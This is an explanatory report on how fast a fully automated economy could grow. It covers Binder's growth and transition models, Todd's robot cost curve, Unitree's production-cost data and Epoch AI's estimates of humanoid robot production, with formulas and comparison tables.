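|---|---|---|
| Robots alone cost ten times more | 0.60 | 24% |
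| New buildings enter use after a one-year wait | 0.60 | 24% |
| Oil and gas need five times the capital | 0.58 | 27% |
| Factories keep today's hours | 0.56 | 29% |
| Nuclear power only, at 2030 costs | 0.50 | 37% |
| New buildings enter use after a two-year wait | 0.49 | 38% |
| Robots and computing both cost ten times more | 0.46 | 42% |
| Solar power with four-hour batteries only, at 2030 costs | 0.45 | 43% |
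| Half of output goes to consumers | 0.40 | 50% |

Assumptions about factory hours are partly assumptions about how well robots work. Binder expects robots to change tools and do maintenance faster than people can, which would put automated plants somewhere between the "normal downtime" and "no downtime" rows of his table. If robots broke down so often that factories produced no more than they do today, growth would be 0.56 per year even at $30,000 a robot. With no downtime, it would be 0.69 even if robots and computing cost ten times more. Robots' reliability can therefore matter more than their price. Running machines harder may also wear them out sooner, but Binder finds that this would lower growth by only about 0.025 per year with round-the-clock factories and 0.09 with no downtime.

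Construction delays slow growth because steel in a half-finished factory produces nothing. Binder multiplies the cost of each building by e^(gτ), where g is the annual growth rate and τ is the average wait in years between committing the materials and using the building. At a growth rate of 0.6 and a wait of one year, every building in effect costs 82% more. Slower growth in turn lowers the multiplier, so he recalculates until the growth rate and the multiplier are consistent.

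The average wait is about half the construction time, because builders commit materials gradually. At today's construction times of one to two years, the wait is six to twelve months, which gives growth of 0.68 to 0.60. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, and Binder thinks robots working around the clock could finish buildings in three to six months. With a three-month wait, growth would be 0.73. Speeding up construction this much could add more to growth than cutting the price of a robot from $100,000 to $30,000.

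Energy shortages may be harder to relieve with better robots. Binder estimates that about 500 billion barrels of oil, a third of all the oil ever extracted, went into building today's capital. About 1,500 billion barrels remain. Building as much capital again would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, including the fuel burned along the way, and an economy five times today's size would take 2,500 to 3,500 billion. Coal is plentiful, but Binder considers burning it on that scale catastrophic for the climate. Metals are much less of a problem. Even if copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines needed twenty times as much capital, growth would fall only to 0.75.

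The alternatives to fossil fuels take a lot of capital to build. Solar power with four hours of battery storage allows growth of 0.45 per year at projected 2030 costs and 0.49 at projected 2035 costs. Binder agreed in a reply to a reader that four hours of storage would not be enough, so growth with a reliable solar grid might be slower still unless storage gets cheaper. In the fourth part of the series, he calculates how long each industry would take to replace its own capital, including everything its suppliers need. Solar power would take about 1.6 years, which limits growth to 0.64 per year however cheap robots become.

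With twice the capital needed for mining and fuel, and average waits of six months for buildings and one month for equipment, Binder's rate drops from 0.79 to 0.59. Adding a standard model of how much people choose to save lowers it further, to 0.32.

Robot costs also have a proportionally smaller effect on growth when everything else takes more capital. For the economy with growth of 0.59, the straight-line approximation gives growth of about 0.40 after a tenfold rise in robot and computing costs, a fall of 32% instead of 42%.

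### Redesigning production around robots

The estimates so far assume that every industry keeps its 2017 methods. Companies chose those methods when workers were expensive, had to be on site and could not be multiplied. In the third part of the series, Binder estimates how much faster growth could be if companies changed their methods, still without new technology.

He starts from a rate of 0.68 per year, after giving each industry its own construction and delivery delays and assuming that AI shortens them to the fastest times anyone has achieved. He then considers four changes:

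- Companies stop paying for things that only human workers need, such as offices, payroll departments and drivers' cabs. This alone raises growth to 0.88, and Binder is most confident about it.
- AI brings average factories closer to the best ones. The top tenth of plants produce roughly 50% more than average from the same inputs, but he assumes that AI can close only a third of the gap.
- Companies build cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. A machine that lasts 30 years is poor value in an economy that doubles every year, because almost all of its working life falls when it is a negligible part of the total.
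- Companies use more robots and less of other machinery, because robot labour is so cheap.

Together these raise growth to between 1.28 and 1.41 per year. The higher figure depends on the limits to how far engineers could cut the cost of each kind of equipment. Binder took those limits from estimates by Anthropic's AI model Claude and notes that no measurements support them.

Binder also used input-output tables from 1947, 1963, 1972 and 1987. With free labour, the American economy could have grown more than twice as fast in 1947 as in 2017, because companies have since replaced workers with machinery that takes longer to reproduce. A steel mill with fifty workers and little equipment is a bad investment at today's wages, but would be a good one if robots did the work. Binder used a computer to choose the cheapest method from any of the five years for each of 97 comparable products, such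 as aluminium and electricity. Using only the products he could compare most reliably, and removing the costs of human workers, he gets a growth rate of 1.12 per year. The most optimistic combination gives 1.84. His central range is 1 to 2 per year, or a doubling time of four to eight months.

These faster rates depend more on cheap robots than the original rate of 0.79 does. Binder calculates that robots and computing would replace a worker for about 8% of the worker's current wage. If both cost ten times more, the share would be roughly 80%. Companies would then have little reason to return to 1947 methods or buy extra robots instead of machinery, so much of the gain from those two changes would disappear.

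The step from 0.68 to 0.88 also depends on dexterity, because a plant that still needs a few people for awkward jobs has to keep some of its washrooms, driver's cabs and payroll staff. The step therefore requires more complete automation than the word "cheap" suggests.

### The supply of chips

A commenter on the first part of the series suggested that advanced computer chips, more than robots or steel, might limit growth. Chipmaking is very complex and has long lead times, so doubling its output every year with current technology could be difficult. The commenter still thought a fairly fast industrial explosion likely, but wanted someone to analyse the problem.

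Binder, posting as djbinder, replied that the answer depends on the starting point. He was calculating how fast an economy could grow once it had the right mix of industries, not how fast today's chip industry could expand. In the economy he describes, chips are a small share of capital even under pessimistic cost assumptions, and a larger chip industry can make up for long lead times. He conceded that he hadn't looked at chips in detail and that one of the broader industries in his tables could contain a hidden bottleneck.

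The commenter doubted that more spending could overcome the lead times, and suggested that chips might become the bottleneck by the fourth doubling, if not the first. Another comment distinguished the most advanced chips, which need scarce extreme-ultraviolet printing machines, from older designs that would be easier to mass-produce. Binder partly addresses the lead times in the third part of the series, where he gives chip factories extra time to start up and allows 90 days to make a chip. The overall growth rate hardly changes. But he still assumes that companies can expand every industry by spending more on it. If only a handful of specialists can build the printing machines, and AI takes years to learn how, his tables would not include the delay.

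The amount of computing each worker needs is even less certain. Carlsmith's plausible range spans four orders of magnitude, so if the central figure is in the middle, the true requirement could be a hundred times higher. Extending the straight line that far, with robots at $30,000, gives growth of about 0.18 per year, or a doubling time of almost four years. Actual growth would be lower, because that many servers would use a lot of power and need constant replacement. For comparison, robot bodies a hundred times more expensive would cost $3 million each, far above today's prices.

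Binder acknowledged in the same reply that computing costs a thousand times higher could slow growth substantially. He expected any slowdown to be brief, because the cost of running AI systems keeps falling.

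## Binder's transition model: growth in the first years after full automation

Binder's growth rate of 0.79 per year applies to an economy that already has the mix of industries that grows fastest. The United States does not, because most of what it makes is for consumers. Machinery is 1.1% of its output today and would be 17% in the fastest-growing economy, so machinery output has to double about four more times than total output. Until it does, there are too few machines to build the factories that would make more of them.

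In the second part of his series, Binder works out how long this rebalancing would take after full automation, again assuming no other new technology.

### A single automated sector

Binder begins with a simple version. Each year investors spend a fraction f of GDP on factories that robots run without human help. These factories put everything they make into building more of themselves, so their capital K grows at the maximum rate g, with the investors' money on top:

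dK/dt = gK + fY

Here Y is today's GDP, which Binder holds constant. Starting from nothing, the automated sector has after t years

K = (fY/g)(e^(gt) − 1)

Binder counts total output as doubled once the automated sector produces as much as the old economy. If a dollar of yearly output takes v dollars of capital, that happens when K = vY, so

t = (1/g) ln(1 + gv/f)

Americans put about 13% of GDP into buildings, equipment and housing. The rest of the economy mostly makes things that a robot factory cannot use, so Binder treats 13% as a rough ceiling for f. Suppose g = 0.6 and v = 3, which is close to the American ratio of capital to yearly output. If f is 13%, gv/f is 13.8, the logarithm of 14.8 is 2.7, and the first doubling takes 4.5 years. If f is only 0.1%, gv/f is 1,800, the logarithm is 7.5, and the first doubling takes 12.5 years. Binder's own figures are about five and twelve years.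 Investing 1/130 as much delays the first doubling by only eight years because the sector can make up the difference by doubling seven more times, at 14 months each.

The formula probably overstates how long the sector would take to match today's output, because v is the ratio of capital to output in today's whole economy, including houses and shops. A sector that grows at 0.6 a year by reinvesting everything must make $0.60 of new capital a year from each dollar of capital it has, so it needs only $1.67 of capital per dollar of annual output, not $3. Its output would match today's after 3.6 years, although its capital would not match today's entire stock until 4.5 years.

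The same reasoning gives a figure for first-year growth. Automated output after t years is f(e^(gt) − 1) as a share of today's GDP. The next table applies this to Binder's long-run growth rates at today's factory hours, with f at 13%:

| Cost of robots and computing | Long-run growth rate per year | Rise in output in the first year | Years until output doubles | Years until capital doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
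| Free | 0.61 | 11% | 3.5 | 4.4 |
| Central estimate | 0.56 | 10% | 3.9 | 4.7 |
| Ten times central | 0.33 | 5% | 6.6 | 6.5 |

Even with free robots, output would rise by only 11% in the first year, whereas an economy growing at a continuous rate of 0.61 per year expands by 84% a year. Paying the central price for robots and computing lowers first-year growth by one percentage point, and paying ten times that price roughly halves it.

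All these figures are generous, because much of the 13% is currently spent on replacing things that wear out. If investors diverted all of it to robot factories, the old economy would slowly deteriorate.

### Seventy-one industries and a planner

Binder's full model deals with this problem by tracking what every industry needs. He groups the economy into 71 industries, since solving the problem for all 398 would take too long. At every moment an imaginary planner decides how much of each industry's capacity to use and how much new capacity to build. No industry can produce more than its existing capital allows, and new capital can only come from what remains after other needs:

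goods for new capital ≤ output − goods used up in production − replacements − consumption

The model holds consumption at today's level, so living standards neither rise nor fall. It also holds net exports fixed, so the United States cannot grow faster by importing extra machine tools.

The planner tries to make the economy as large as possible by the end of the period, in the proportions that allow the fastest growth. A different goal would change little, because a planner looking far enough ahead should get onto the fastest growth path first, a result economists call the turnpike theorem. For example, a planner who ultimately wanted shoes would still build up machinery and metals, and switch to shoes only near the end.

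There is no single moment when this economy doubles, because its industries grow at very different speeds. Machinery and metals double within months and construction takes somewhat longer. Utilities, which supply the energy, are the slowest of the four industries that Binder plots. They are already a large part of the economy, and power stations take a lot of capital to build. Since everything else needs energy, Binder uses the output of utilities as his best single measure of the economy's size. The table gives the number of years it takes to reach each multiple of today's level:

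| Energy output | Free labour, today's hours | Central robot and computing costs, today's hours | Central costs, round the clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4.1 | 4.3 | 2.4 |
| 4 times | 5.8 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| 8 times | 7.2 | 7.7 | 4.9 |

In the middle column, the first doubling takes 4.3 years, the second 1.9 and the third 1.5. The long-run doubling time in that scenario is 1.3 years, so by the third doubling the economy is growing at nearly its maximum rate.

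Including the cost of robots and computing in the model delays the first doubling by 0.2 years. The delay grows to 0.4 years by the second doubling and 0.5 by the third, because growth is slightly slower during each doubling.

Running everything round the clock brings the first doubling forward by 1.9 years, nearly ten times as much. Some of that gain comes before anyone has built anything. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, American utilities run at 73% of capacity, so full use could raise their output by up to 37%. Power companies keep some of that slack for peaks in demand, though, so they would probably not want to use all of it. In factories, the gain depends on how reliable the robots are, so reliability could matter much more than price in the first few years, as it can in the long run.

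### What first-year growth means

Growth in the first year could be zero or well over 100%, depending on what one measures. Machinery and metals more than double, while consumption doesn't grow because Binder holds it fixed. Energy output takes 4.3 years to double for the first time, an average growth rate of 17% a year. Its growth in the first year is probably lower, since growth speeds up as the economy rebalances. With round-the-clock operation the average is 33% a year, but first-year growth is harder to judge because part of the increase could come immediately.

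Doubling machinery output would at first raise total output by only about 1%, because machinery makes up 1.1% of the economy. Binder finds that energy output cannot double within two years of full automation, even if the planner reinvests everything above today's consumption. His estimate that an automated economy doubles every year therefore overstates growth in the first year.

GDP could grow at yet another rate. In his August article, Binder expects the prices of physical goods to rise in the short run, as investors outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers. Spending on machinery would then rise faster than the number of machines. He thinks factories might even hire more human workers during the boom.

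The number of robots starts near zero, so its percentage growth in the first year means little. With round-the-clock operation and robots at $30,000 each, the number passes 20 million around the fourth year and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth. From then on it doubles about once a year. Binder considers the early part of this path broadly comparable with Denain and Rivière's estimate of what human-run factories could make, allowing extra time for the first robot factories to open.

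Twenty million robots at $30,000 each would cost $600 billion, or 1.2% of the roughly $50 trillion of fixed assets in the United States, which is why their price has so little effect. At $300,000 each they would cost $6 trillion, or 12%, and that spending would have to come while the economy was still short of machinery.

None of Binder's three scenarios has robots that expensive. If each further multiple of the central cost added 0.2 years, robots and computing at ten times the central cost would delay the first doubling of energy output by 1.8 years, to about 6.1 years at today's factory hours. The simple formula gives a similar delay of 1.8 to 2.7 years. Both estimates are rough, and because the 0.2 is the difference between two rounded numbers, the true figure could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.3 years.

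### Construction delays, saving and old buildings

So far, new factories and power stations have started work as soon as the planner paid for them. Binder adds delays by making investment use up materials immediately while the finished capital appears later. He also limits how much the economy can save and, in a separate test, lets the planner tear down old buildings and equipment for reuse. The first row of this table uses today's factory hours, and the rows below "Round-the-clock operation" all start from the 2.4-year case:

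| Change | First doubling of energy output, years | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Central robot and computing costs instead of free labour | 4.1 → 4.3 | +0.2 |
| Round-the-clock operation | 4.3 → 2.4 | −1.9 |
| New capital arrives half a year late | 2.4 → 4.1 | +1.7 |
| New capital arrives a year late | 2.4 → 5.6 | +3.2 |
| Economy saves at most 50% of GDP | 2.4 → 2.6 | +0.2 |
| Economy saves at most 30% of GDP | 2.4 → 3.8 | +1.4 |
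| Planner reuses old buildings and equipment | slightly under 2.4 | a few months at most |

A half-year delay matters about eight times as much as the central cost of robots and computing. Binder thinks realistic delays are half a year for buildings and about five weeks for equipment. These average 0.3 to 0.5 years across all capital and put the first doubling at about four years. Slow or clumsy robots could take much longer to build a factory, so their working speed affects growth through construction time as well as through the number of robots industry has to buy.

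Binder applies the same delay to every industry, although a power station takes longer to build than a lathe. This simplification may not matter much, because in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*, replacing two broad delays with a separate one for each industry raises the long-run growth rate only from 0.63 to 0.68 per year.

Saving is harder to predict, because it depends on what people want. In the 2.4-year case, investment passes 60% of output by the second year and approaches 90% by the fourth, compared with about 18% of GDP for US private investment today. This case holds consumption flat, and Binder accepts that no real economy would do that for so long. When he lets consumption grow after the first year, even a fast rise delays the first doubling only to about 3.2 years. Consumption cannot rise straight away because several industries already send all their surplus output to consumers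 and have nothing left to expand with. If the economy never saves more than 20% of GDP, the first doubling takes just under six years.

People would have good reasons to consume more. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. Fear of a catastrophe could also make saving for the future less attractive. Rivalry between countries, however, would encourage them to save more. In an example from *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, two equal countries could each grow at 0.8 per year, but one reinvests everything and the other only half. After two years, the first produces about twice as much as the second. Raising the savings rate above about 70% makes no difference to the first doubling, because above that rate growth is limited by how quickly the machinery and construction industries can expand.

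The effects of delays and low saving roughly add up. With savings of at most 50% and a half-year delay, energy output doubles after 4.3 years and again 2.3 years later. With savings of at most 30% and a one-year delay, the first doubling takes 6.7 years. Binder considers four to five years the most plausible range. Replacing free labour with central robot costs changes the forecast by a small amount compared with that range, but a tenfold rise in cost would change it by more than the range's width.

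Tearing down old capital helps little, even when the planner can recover an unrealistically large share of it, because most buildings and machines are already producing things people need. Much of what the economy could spare is housing, which is of little use for making steel.

### When the clock starts

Binder measures all these times from the day of full automation. In a comment on *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, he wrote that he assumes the research needed to create AI and robotic workers has already been done. Slow progress in dexterity would therefore delay the first doubling of energy output without changing any of his figures.

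In practice, a five-year wait for better robot hands might delay the doubling by less than five years. Robots that can do only some jobs, along with human workers directed by AI, could expand the machinery and metal industries in the meantime. Binder expects the economy to have shifted substantially towards automation and capital goods by the time full automation is possible, which would shorten the transition. Slow progress in dexterity could therefore delay full automation but make growth in its first year faster, because much of the rebalancing would already have happened.

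Binder expects two other early problems to slow growth in the first years. Real investors might hesitate where his simulated planner acts at once, and the first robot crews might take longer to build a factory than later ones. He leaves both out of the simulation, along with any earlier shift towards capital goods, because he considers them at least as uncertain as the construction delays.

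## Todd's cost curve: how cheap robots become as output grows

In Binder's model the cost of a robot is an input, set at either $30,000 or $300,000. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours, estimated how the cost would change as factories made more robots. His order-of-magnitude estimates, published in January 2025, are for a world in which robots can do many physical jobs. He expects a thousandfold rise in output to cut the cost of a robot to a tenth. He also thinks converted car factories could make a billion robots a year within about five years.

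### A 20% fall with each doubling

Todd starts with a humanoid that costs $100,000 to make, and guesses that companies make perhaps 10,000 a year. He assumes the cost falls by 20% each time production doubles, as happened with solar power. Raising output from 10,000 to 10 million a year takes ten doublings, which brings the cost down to about $10,000, roughly what a car costs to manufacture.

With a learning rate of λ, the cost after n doublings is

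C = $100,000 × (1 − λ)^n

Learning rates are usually based on cumulative production (every unit ever made), but Todd uses yearly output. If output grows at a steady exponential rate, the two double equally fast, so the difference hardly affects his result.

The projected robot cost depends heavily on the learning rate. Todd found estimates of 5% to 40% for other industries and took 20% as a reasonable midpoint. Reaching his later figure of a billion robots a year from 10,000 would take 16.6 doublings, not ten, so the table gives results for both numbers of doublings. The last column applies a minimum cost of $2,000.

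| Learning rate | 10 million a year | 1 billion a year | 10 million a year, with a $2,000 floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $59,900 | $42,700 | $60,700 |
| 10% | $34,900 | $17,400 | $36,200 |
| 20% | $10,700 | $2,500 | $12,500 |
| 30% | $2,800 | $270 | $4,800 |
| 40% | $600 | $21 | $2,600 |

The metal, motors and batteries for an 80-kilogram robot would cost more than $21, and probably more than $600. Experience removes waste, speeds up assembly and improves designs, but every robot still needs materials and energy. The formula has no lower limit, so it fails once materials and energy make up most of the cost.

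Todd estimates the limit by comparing robots with cars. A humanoid uses about a tenth of the materials, so it might eventually cost $1,000. He doubles this in case the parts for fine movement remain hard to make. With F as the floor, the formula becomes

C = F + ($100,000 − F) × (1 − λ)^n

The floor makes almost no difference at a learning rate of 5%. At 40% it accounts for most of the cost.

### From the cost of a robot to the cost of an hour

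Todd assumes that a robot works 24 hours a day for three years, or 26,280 hours. He budgets a third of the robot's cost each year for maintenance. The robot draws 0.3 kilowatts, which costs about three cents an hour.

| Cost of robot | Hardware per hour | Maintenance per hour | Total with electricity, before AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $3.81 | $3.77 | $7.60 |
| $10,000 | $0.38 | $0.38 | $0.79 |
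| $2,000 | $0.08 | $0.08 | $0.18 |

Running the AI could at first cost another $10 an hour. In a note to the post, Todd estimates that a person takes in or produces about 300 tokens (pieces of words) a minute, and that video might multiply this by ten. He priced the resulting 180,000 tokens an hour using o1, then OpenAI's most expensive model. He expects the computing needed for the same work to fall by two-thirds each year, which would reduce the AI cost to 37 cents an hour after three years and about a cent after six. In the first year, when AI would be most of the hourly cost, cutting the cost of a robot from $10,000 to $2,000 would save only 61 cents out of nearly $11 an hour.

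Todd's hourly cost depends on how long he assumes a robot lasts. *How much will robots cost in the future?* (2026), by RethinkX, a think tank that expects robots to replace most human labour, also starts with a $10,000 robot but assumes it works 22 hours a day for five years. This lowers the hardware cost from Todd's 38 cents an hour to 25 cents. If the robot lasted only one year on Todd's schedule, the hardware would cost $1.14 an hour.

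Commenters on Todd's post thought he had underestimated the cost of maintenance. One said that factories in Mexico pay the flights, hotels and wages of technicians who come to service automated equipment. Todd replied that robot repair shops would become as common as garages, and that a robot with a three-year life wouldn't need much maintenance to last that long. The commenter answered that a car driven 20 hours a day would cover about a million miles in three years, 22 times the American average. He estimated that maintenance at that rate would come to 220% of the purchase price instead of 10%.

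If that is a yearly figure, a $10,000 robot would cost about $2.90 an hour, not counting the cost of AI, which is far less than a worker in a rich country costs. A $100,000 robot would cost $29 an hour, and few employers would want one. Poor reliability is therefore a much bigger obstacle while robots are expensive.

### What robots have cost since 2023

Most published figures are selling prices, which can fall without any change in the cost of production. Unitree, a Chinese company that says it sold more humanoids than any other in 2025, disclosed both before listing its shares. Its prospectus, 宇树科技's *首次公开发行股票并在科创板上市招股说明书* (2026), gives sales and total production costs for each type of product. Dividing one by the other gives these averages, converted at 6.9 yuan to the dollar:

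| Year | Humanoids sold | Average price | Average production cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | $86,000 | $10,600 |
| 2024 | 412 | $37,700 | $11,600 |
| 2025 | 5,215 | $24,100 | $8,900 |

Unitree warns that its 2023 prices are not comparable with later ones, because it sold only five early machines at a time when humanoids were scarce. RethinkX nevertheless cites, as evidence of steeply falling costs, a manufacturer whose average price fell from about $85,000 in 2023 to $25,000 in 2025, figures that match Unitree's. Unitree's average production cost fell by only 16% over those two years. Nearly all of the price drop came from a lower gross margin, which shrank from 88% to 63% as Unitree moved to a smaller model and faced more competitors.

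Todd's $100,000 therefore looks more like a price than a production cost. Unitree's five full-size robots cost about as much to make in 2023 as Todd expected robots to cost after ten doublings. Unitree had an advantage because it already made robot dogs and could use some of the same parts. Its average robot may also lack the hands that factory work requires, because Unitree sells dexterous hands separately.

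Unitree's figures suggest a learning rate of roughly 7%, meaning that average cost fell by about 7% each time total sales doubled. China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026) reports that the company had sold 5,632 humanoids by the end of 2025, up from 417 a year earlier. Average cost fell by 23% over those 3.8 doublings. The rate for any one model may be lower, because small robots made up a growing share of sales.

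On the other hand, Unitree had already learned a lot from making robot dogs. Its total sales of dogs and humanoids since 2022 doubled only 1.7 times in 2025, which would put the learning rate at about 15%.

The robot dogs have a longer record. Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics IPO Reaches Key Milestone* reports that 2,403 were sold in 2022. Counting from that year, cumulative sales doubled 2.7 times between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, while the average production cost fell from about $3,100 to $1,900. The cost therefore fell 17% per doubling, fairly close to Todd's 20%. Including any sales before 2022 would raise this estimate, but if sales shifted towards cheaper models, it is already too high.

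These estimates cover one company over a year or two, but they make 20% look slightly optimistic and 40% very unlikely. They also cast doubt on the 40% yearly fall that Forethought took from Goldman Sachs, since Unitree's costs fell by only 23% in 2025, even though it sold nearly 13 times as many humanoids and more of them were small.

Further falls in cost will depend mostly on suppliers. Materials, including purchased parts, made up 82% of Unitree's production costs in 2025, and the share was higher for humanoids than for its other products, so at least $7,000 of the average humanoid's $8,900 cost was materials. Automating all of Unitree's own assembly would save less than a fifth of the cost. For the cost to get anywhere near Todd's $2,000, suppliers would also have to make motors, gears and chips much more cheaply.

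List prices also vary with size. Unitree's medium-sized G1 went on sale in May 2024 from 85,000 yuan (about $12,300), according to Gasgoo's *Unitree Wins IPO Approval as Robot Makers Face Tougher Profit Challenges*. Yicai Global's *Unitree Robotics Files for USD608 Million IPO in Shanghai* reported the same starting price when the company filed for its listing, while comparable foreign robots cost between $30,000 and more than $130,000. The average Unitree humanoid in 2025 sold for almost twice the G1's starting price, probably because many customers chose full-size robots or better-equipped versions.

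The compact R1 is cheaper still. Unitree cut the R1's starting price from 39,900 to 29,900 yuan in June 2026, according to Xinhua's *Unitree makes humanoid robots more affordable* (2026). Yicai Global had earlier listed a version called the R1 Air at the lower price, so the cut may partly reflect a more basic model.

Outside China, 1X's home robot NEO costs $20,000, or $499 a month, according to RethinkX. Tesla is aiming for $20,000 to $30,000 for its Optimus humanoid once it makes them in large numbers. In June 2026, Optimus was not yet on sale and cost considerably more than that to build.

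Prices may have continued to fall faster than costs in 2026. Unitree's gross margin across all its products dropped by about 5.7 percentage points in the first nine months, according to Gasgoo's *Unitree's First Post-IPO Earnings* (2026). A change in product mix could also explain the drop.

### Converting car factories

Todd uses the car industry to estimate how production could reach a billion robots a year. Carmakers produce about 90 million cars a year, which at 1,500 kilograms each comes to 135 billion kilograms. If factories could use half of that capacity to make 80-kilogram robots, they would produce about 840 million a year.

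This calculation and the $1,000 cost estimate are both based on counting a robot as roughly a tenth of a car. At $10,000 each, 90 million cars cost $900 billion to make. The same amount spread over 840 million robots is about $1,070 per robot. If robots are harder to make than their weight suggests, Todd's output estimate is too high and his cost estimate is too low.

Commenters thought robots would be harder to make than cars, because a kilogram of robot contains more motors and joints than a kilogram of car and needs more time on machines. Todd agreed that he should have allowed for this and suggested a factor of two. He pointed out that some robots would be lighter than he assumed, and that converting only half of the car factories would still produce about half a billion robots a year. If output were only a quarter of what he expected, there would be two fewer doublings, which at a 20%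 learning rate would make each robot 56% more expensive. Switching to a 10% learning rate would raise the cost much more.

Another reader thought robots should be compared with surgical robots and the chambers used to make computer chips, which can cost around $3 million, rather than with cars. He predicted that getting from the laboratory to mass production would take 20 years. Unitree's costs suggest this is far too pessimistic for a robot's body, though perhaps less so for very precise hands. He also argued that factories usually stop because a part is missing, and component shortages could indeed delay production long after the car factories were ready.

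Todd supported his five-year timescale with the Second World War, when car companies switched to making planes and tanks within a few years. A commenter who looked at the figures thought that combat aircraft production had grown about tenfold in the first one to two years and then roughly doubled each year. He still guessed that humans could get from 10,000 robots a year to a billion in five years. That would require tenfold growth every year, and Todd noted that wartime factories "didn't quite achieve that". At the wartime growth rates, the same increase would take about 15 years.

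Todd thought profit margins of 90–99% would give companies a huge incentive to expand, but he suspected that incentives and coordination were stronger during the war. He also thought that a robot factory might differ more from a car factory than wartime aircraft factories did. The commenter disagreed, because cars and robots use the same kinds of batteries, motors, sensors and electronics.

Without conversion, Todd expects expansion to take much longer. If output doubled every year, as Tesla's car production did in many years, going from 10,000 robots to a billion would take 17 years. At 30% growth a year, which he regards as a lower bound because many large companies have sustained it, it would take 44 years. He guesses that superintelligent AI could make expansion two to ten times faster than in the past, which would shorten the 17 years to between two and nine.

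### When cost could change the start date

In Binder's model, the cost of robots has only a modest effect on how fast an automated economy grows. It could have a larger effect on when growth begins, because it determines which jobs are worth giving to robots first. If robots are worth buying early, those orders fund new factories years before robots can do everything.

Suppose early robots run day and night at half human speed and wear out after one year. The work is worth $20 an hour when a person does it, so each robot does $10 of work an hour. The AI costs $1 an hour, and the other running costs follow Todd's assumptions. The robot then pays for itself only if it costs less than about $59,000.

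If robots start at $100,000 each and output starts at 10,000 a year, a 20% learning rate brings the cost down to $59,000 once output reaches about 51,000 a year. Schurman (2026), in *Tesla Targets 1,000 Optimus Robots Produced Weekly In Rapid Production Ramp-Up*, reports that Tesla alone has a target equivalent to 52,000 a year. At a 5% learning rate, output would have to reach about 12.5 million a year to bring the cost down as far. If output doubled every year, the robots would start to pay after 2.4 years at the 20% rate and after about ten years at the 5% rate.

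Until robots are cheap enough for ordinary work, manufacturers have to sell them to other customers. In the first nine months of 2025, research and education accounted for 74% of Unitree's humanoid revenue, according to Gasgoo, and commercial uses such as exhibitions and shopping centres accounted for another 17%. Customers like these could plausibly buy 51,000 robots a year, but they are very unlikely to buy 12.5 million. If learning is slow, the industry might stop growing before robots become cheap enough, unless investors or governments cover the losses.

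Falling costs can make sales accelerate by themselves if customers respond strongly enough. Let X be the number of robots made so far. The cost is then proportional to X^(−b), where b is 0.32 for a 20% learning rate. Suppose the price follows the cost, and each 1% cut in price raises yearly sales by e%. Then

dX/dt = kX^(be)

where k is a constant. If be is greater than 1, the growth rate rises as robots accumulate, and if it is less than 1, growth slows down. With a 20% learning rate, e has to be above 3.1. With a 10% rate, it has to be above 6.6. Demand might be that sensitive when robots first become cheaper than workers, since many jobs pay similar wages and would become profitable to automate at about the same time.

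Sales so far are not enough to establish how sensitive demand is to price. Unitree sold 12.7 times as many humanoids in 2025 as in 2024, after the average price fell by 36%. But it also sold more than three times as many robot dogs, even though their average price fell by only 6%. The company attributes much of its growth to progress in AI, government support and publicity from its robots' appearance on China's most-watched television gala.

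For small and medium-sized humanoids, price no longer seems to be the main obstacle. Unitree's customers paid an average of $24,100 per humanoid in 2025. At that price, Todd's assumptions give a cost of less than $2 an hour, excluding AI. Even if the robot lasted one year and worked at half speed, the equivalent of an hour of human work would cost about $7. Yet industrial uses brought in only 9% of Unitree's humanoid revenue. *增收不增利，宇树科技第三季度净利润环比下降49.55%* (胡, 2026) reports that Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, has said cost, technology and market acceptance all still limit large-scale use.

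Making these robots cheaper would probably do little to bring the start date forward until they can do more kinds of work. But if a full-size robot with good hands still costs more than $100,000 and is slow or breaks down often, a faster learning rate could make it worth buying several years earlier.

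## Epoch AI's production study: factories, gearboxes and hands

Once a robot is good enough and cheap enough to buy, manufacturers still have to make it in large numbers. In their April 2026 study for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière suppose that robots suddenly become able to do most manual work, that companies want as many as they can get, and that funding is not a constraint.

If this happened at the end of 2027, they think manufacturers could clearly make 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. They consider 5 to 10 million plausible, and think more than 15 million would require things to go unusually well. Even 10 million is a hundredth of the billion a year that Todd thought possible within about five years. The biggest obstacle is the supply of gearboxes for the robots' joints.

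### Robot production so far

Denain and Rivière estimate how many robots of each type the world made in 2025, and how fast output grew from 2022 to 2025:

| Type | Made in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Robot dogs | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

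Epoch AI's researchers distrust the humanoid trend, which would give about 75 million humanoids a year if extended to 2031. Going from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is much easier than going from half a million to a million, and most buyers wanted humanoids for research or marketing. The researchers trust the figures for robot dogs more, because customers already use the dogs for inspection and security.

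So far the humanoid trend has slowed only a little. Counterpoint Research (2026), a market research firm, counted more than 22,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. It counted another 16,000 in the third quarter, according to Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026). The growth from the average first-half quarter to the third quarter implies a doubling time of about eight months. The third-quarter pace equals 64,000 a year. If it doubled every nine months, it would reach about 230,000 a year by the end of 2027, slightly more than the 200,000 that Denain and Rivière assume.

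Other counts of humanoid robot shipments for the first half of 2026 vary by a factor of two. TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) gives about 19,100, and Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026) reports that the research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000. Tao and Zhang's *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026) reports that a Chinese industry committee counted more than 40,000 from China alone. The counts probably use different definitions of a humanoid. At the current pace, a factor of two is only six to nine months of growth.

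The doubts about who is buying humanoids still apply. Of the humanoids Counterpoint Research counted, more than 60% went to entertainment, research and data collection, 13% to manufacturing and 5% to logistics.

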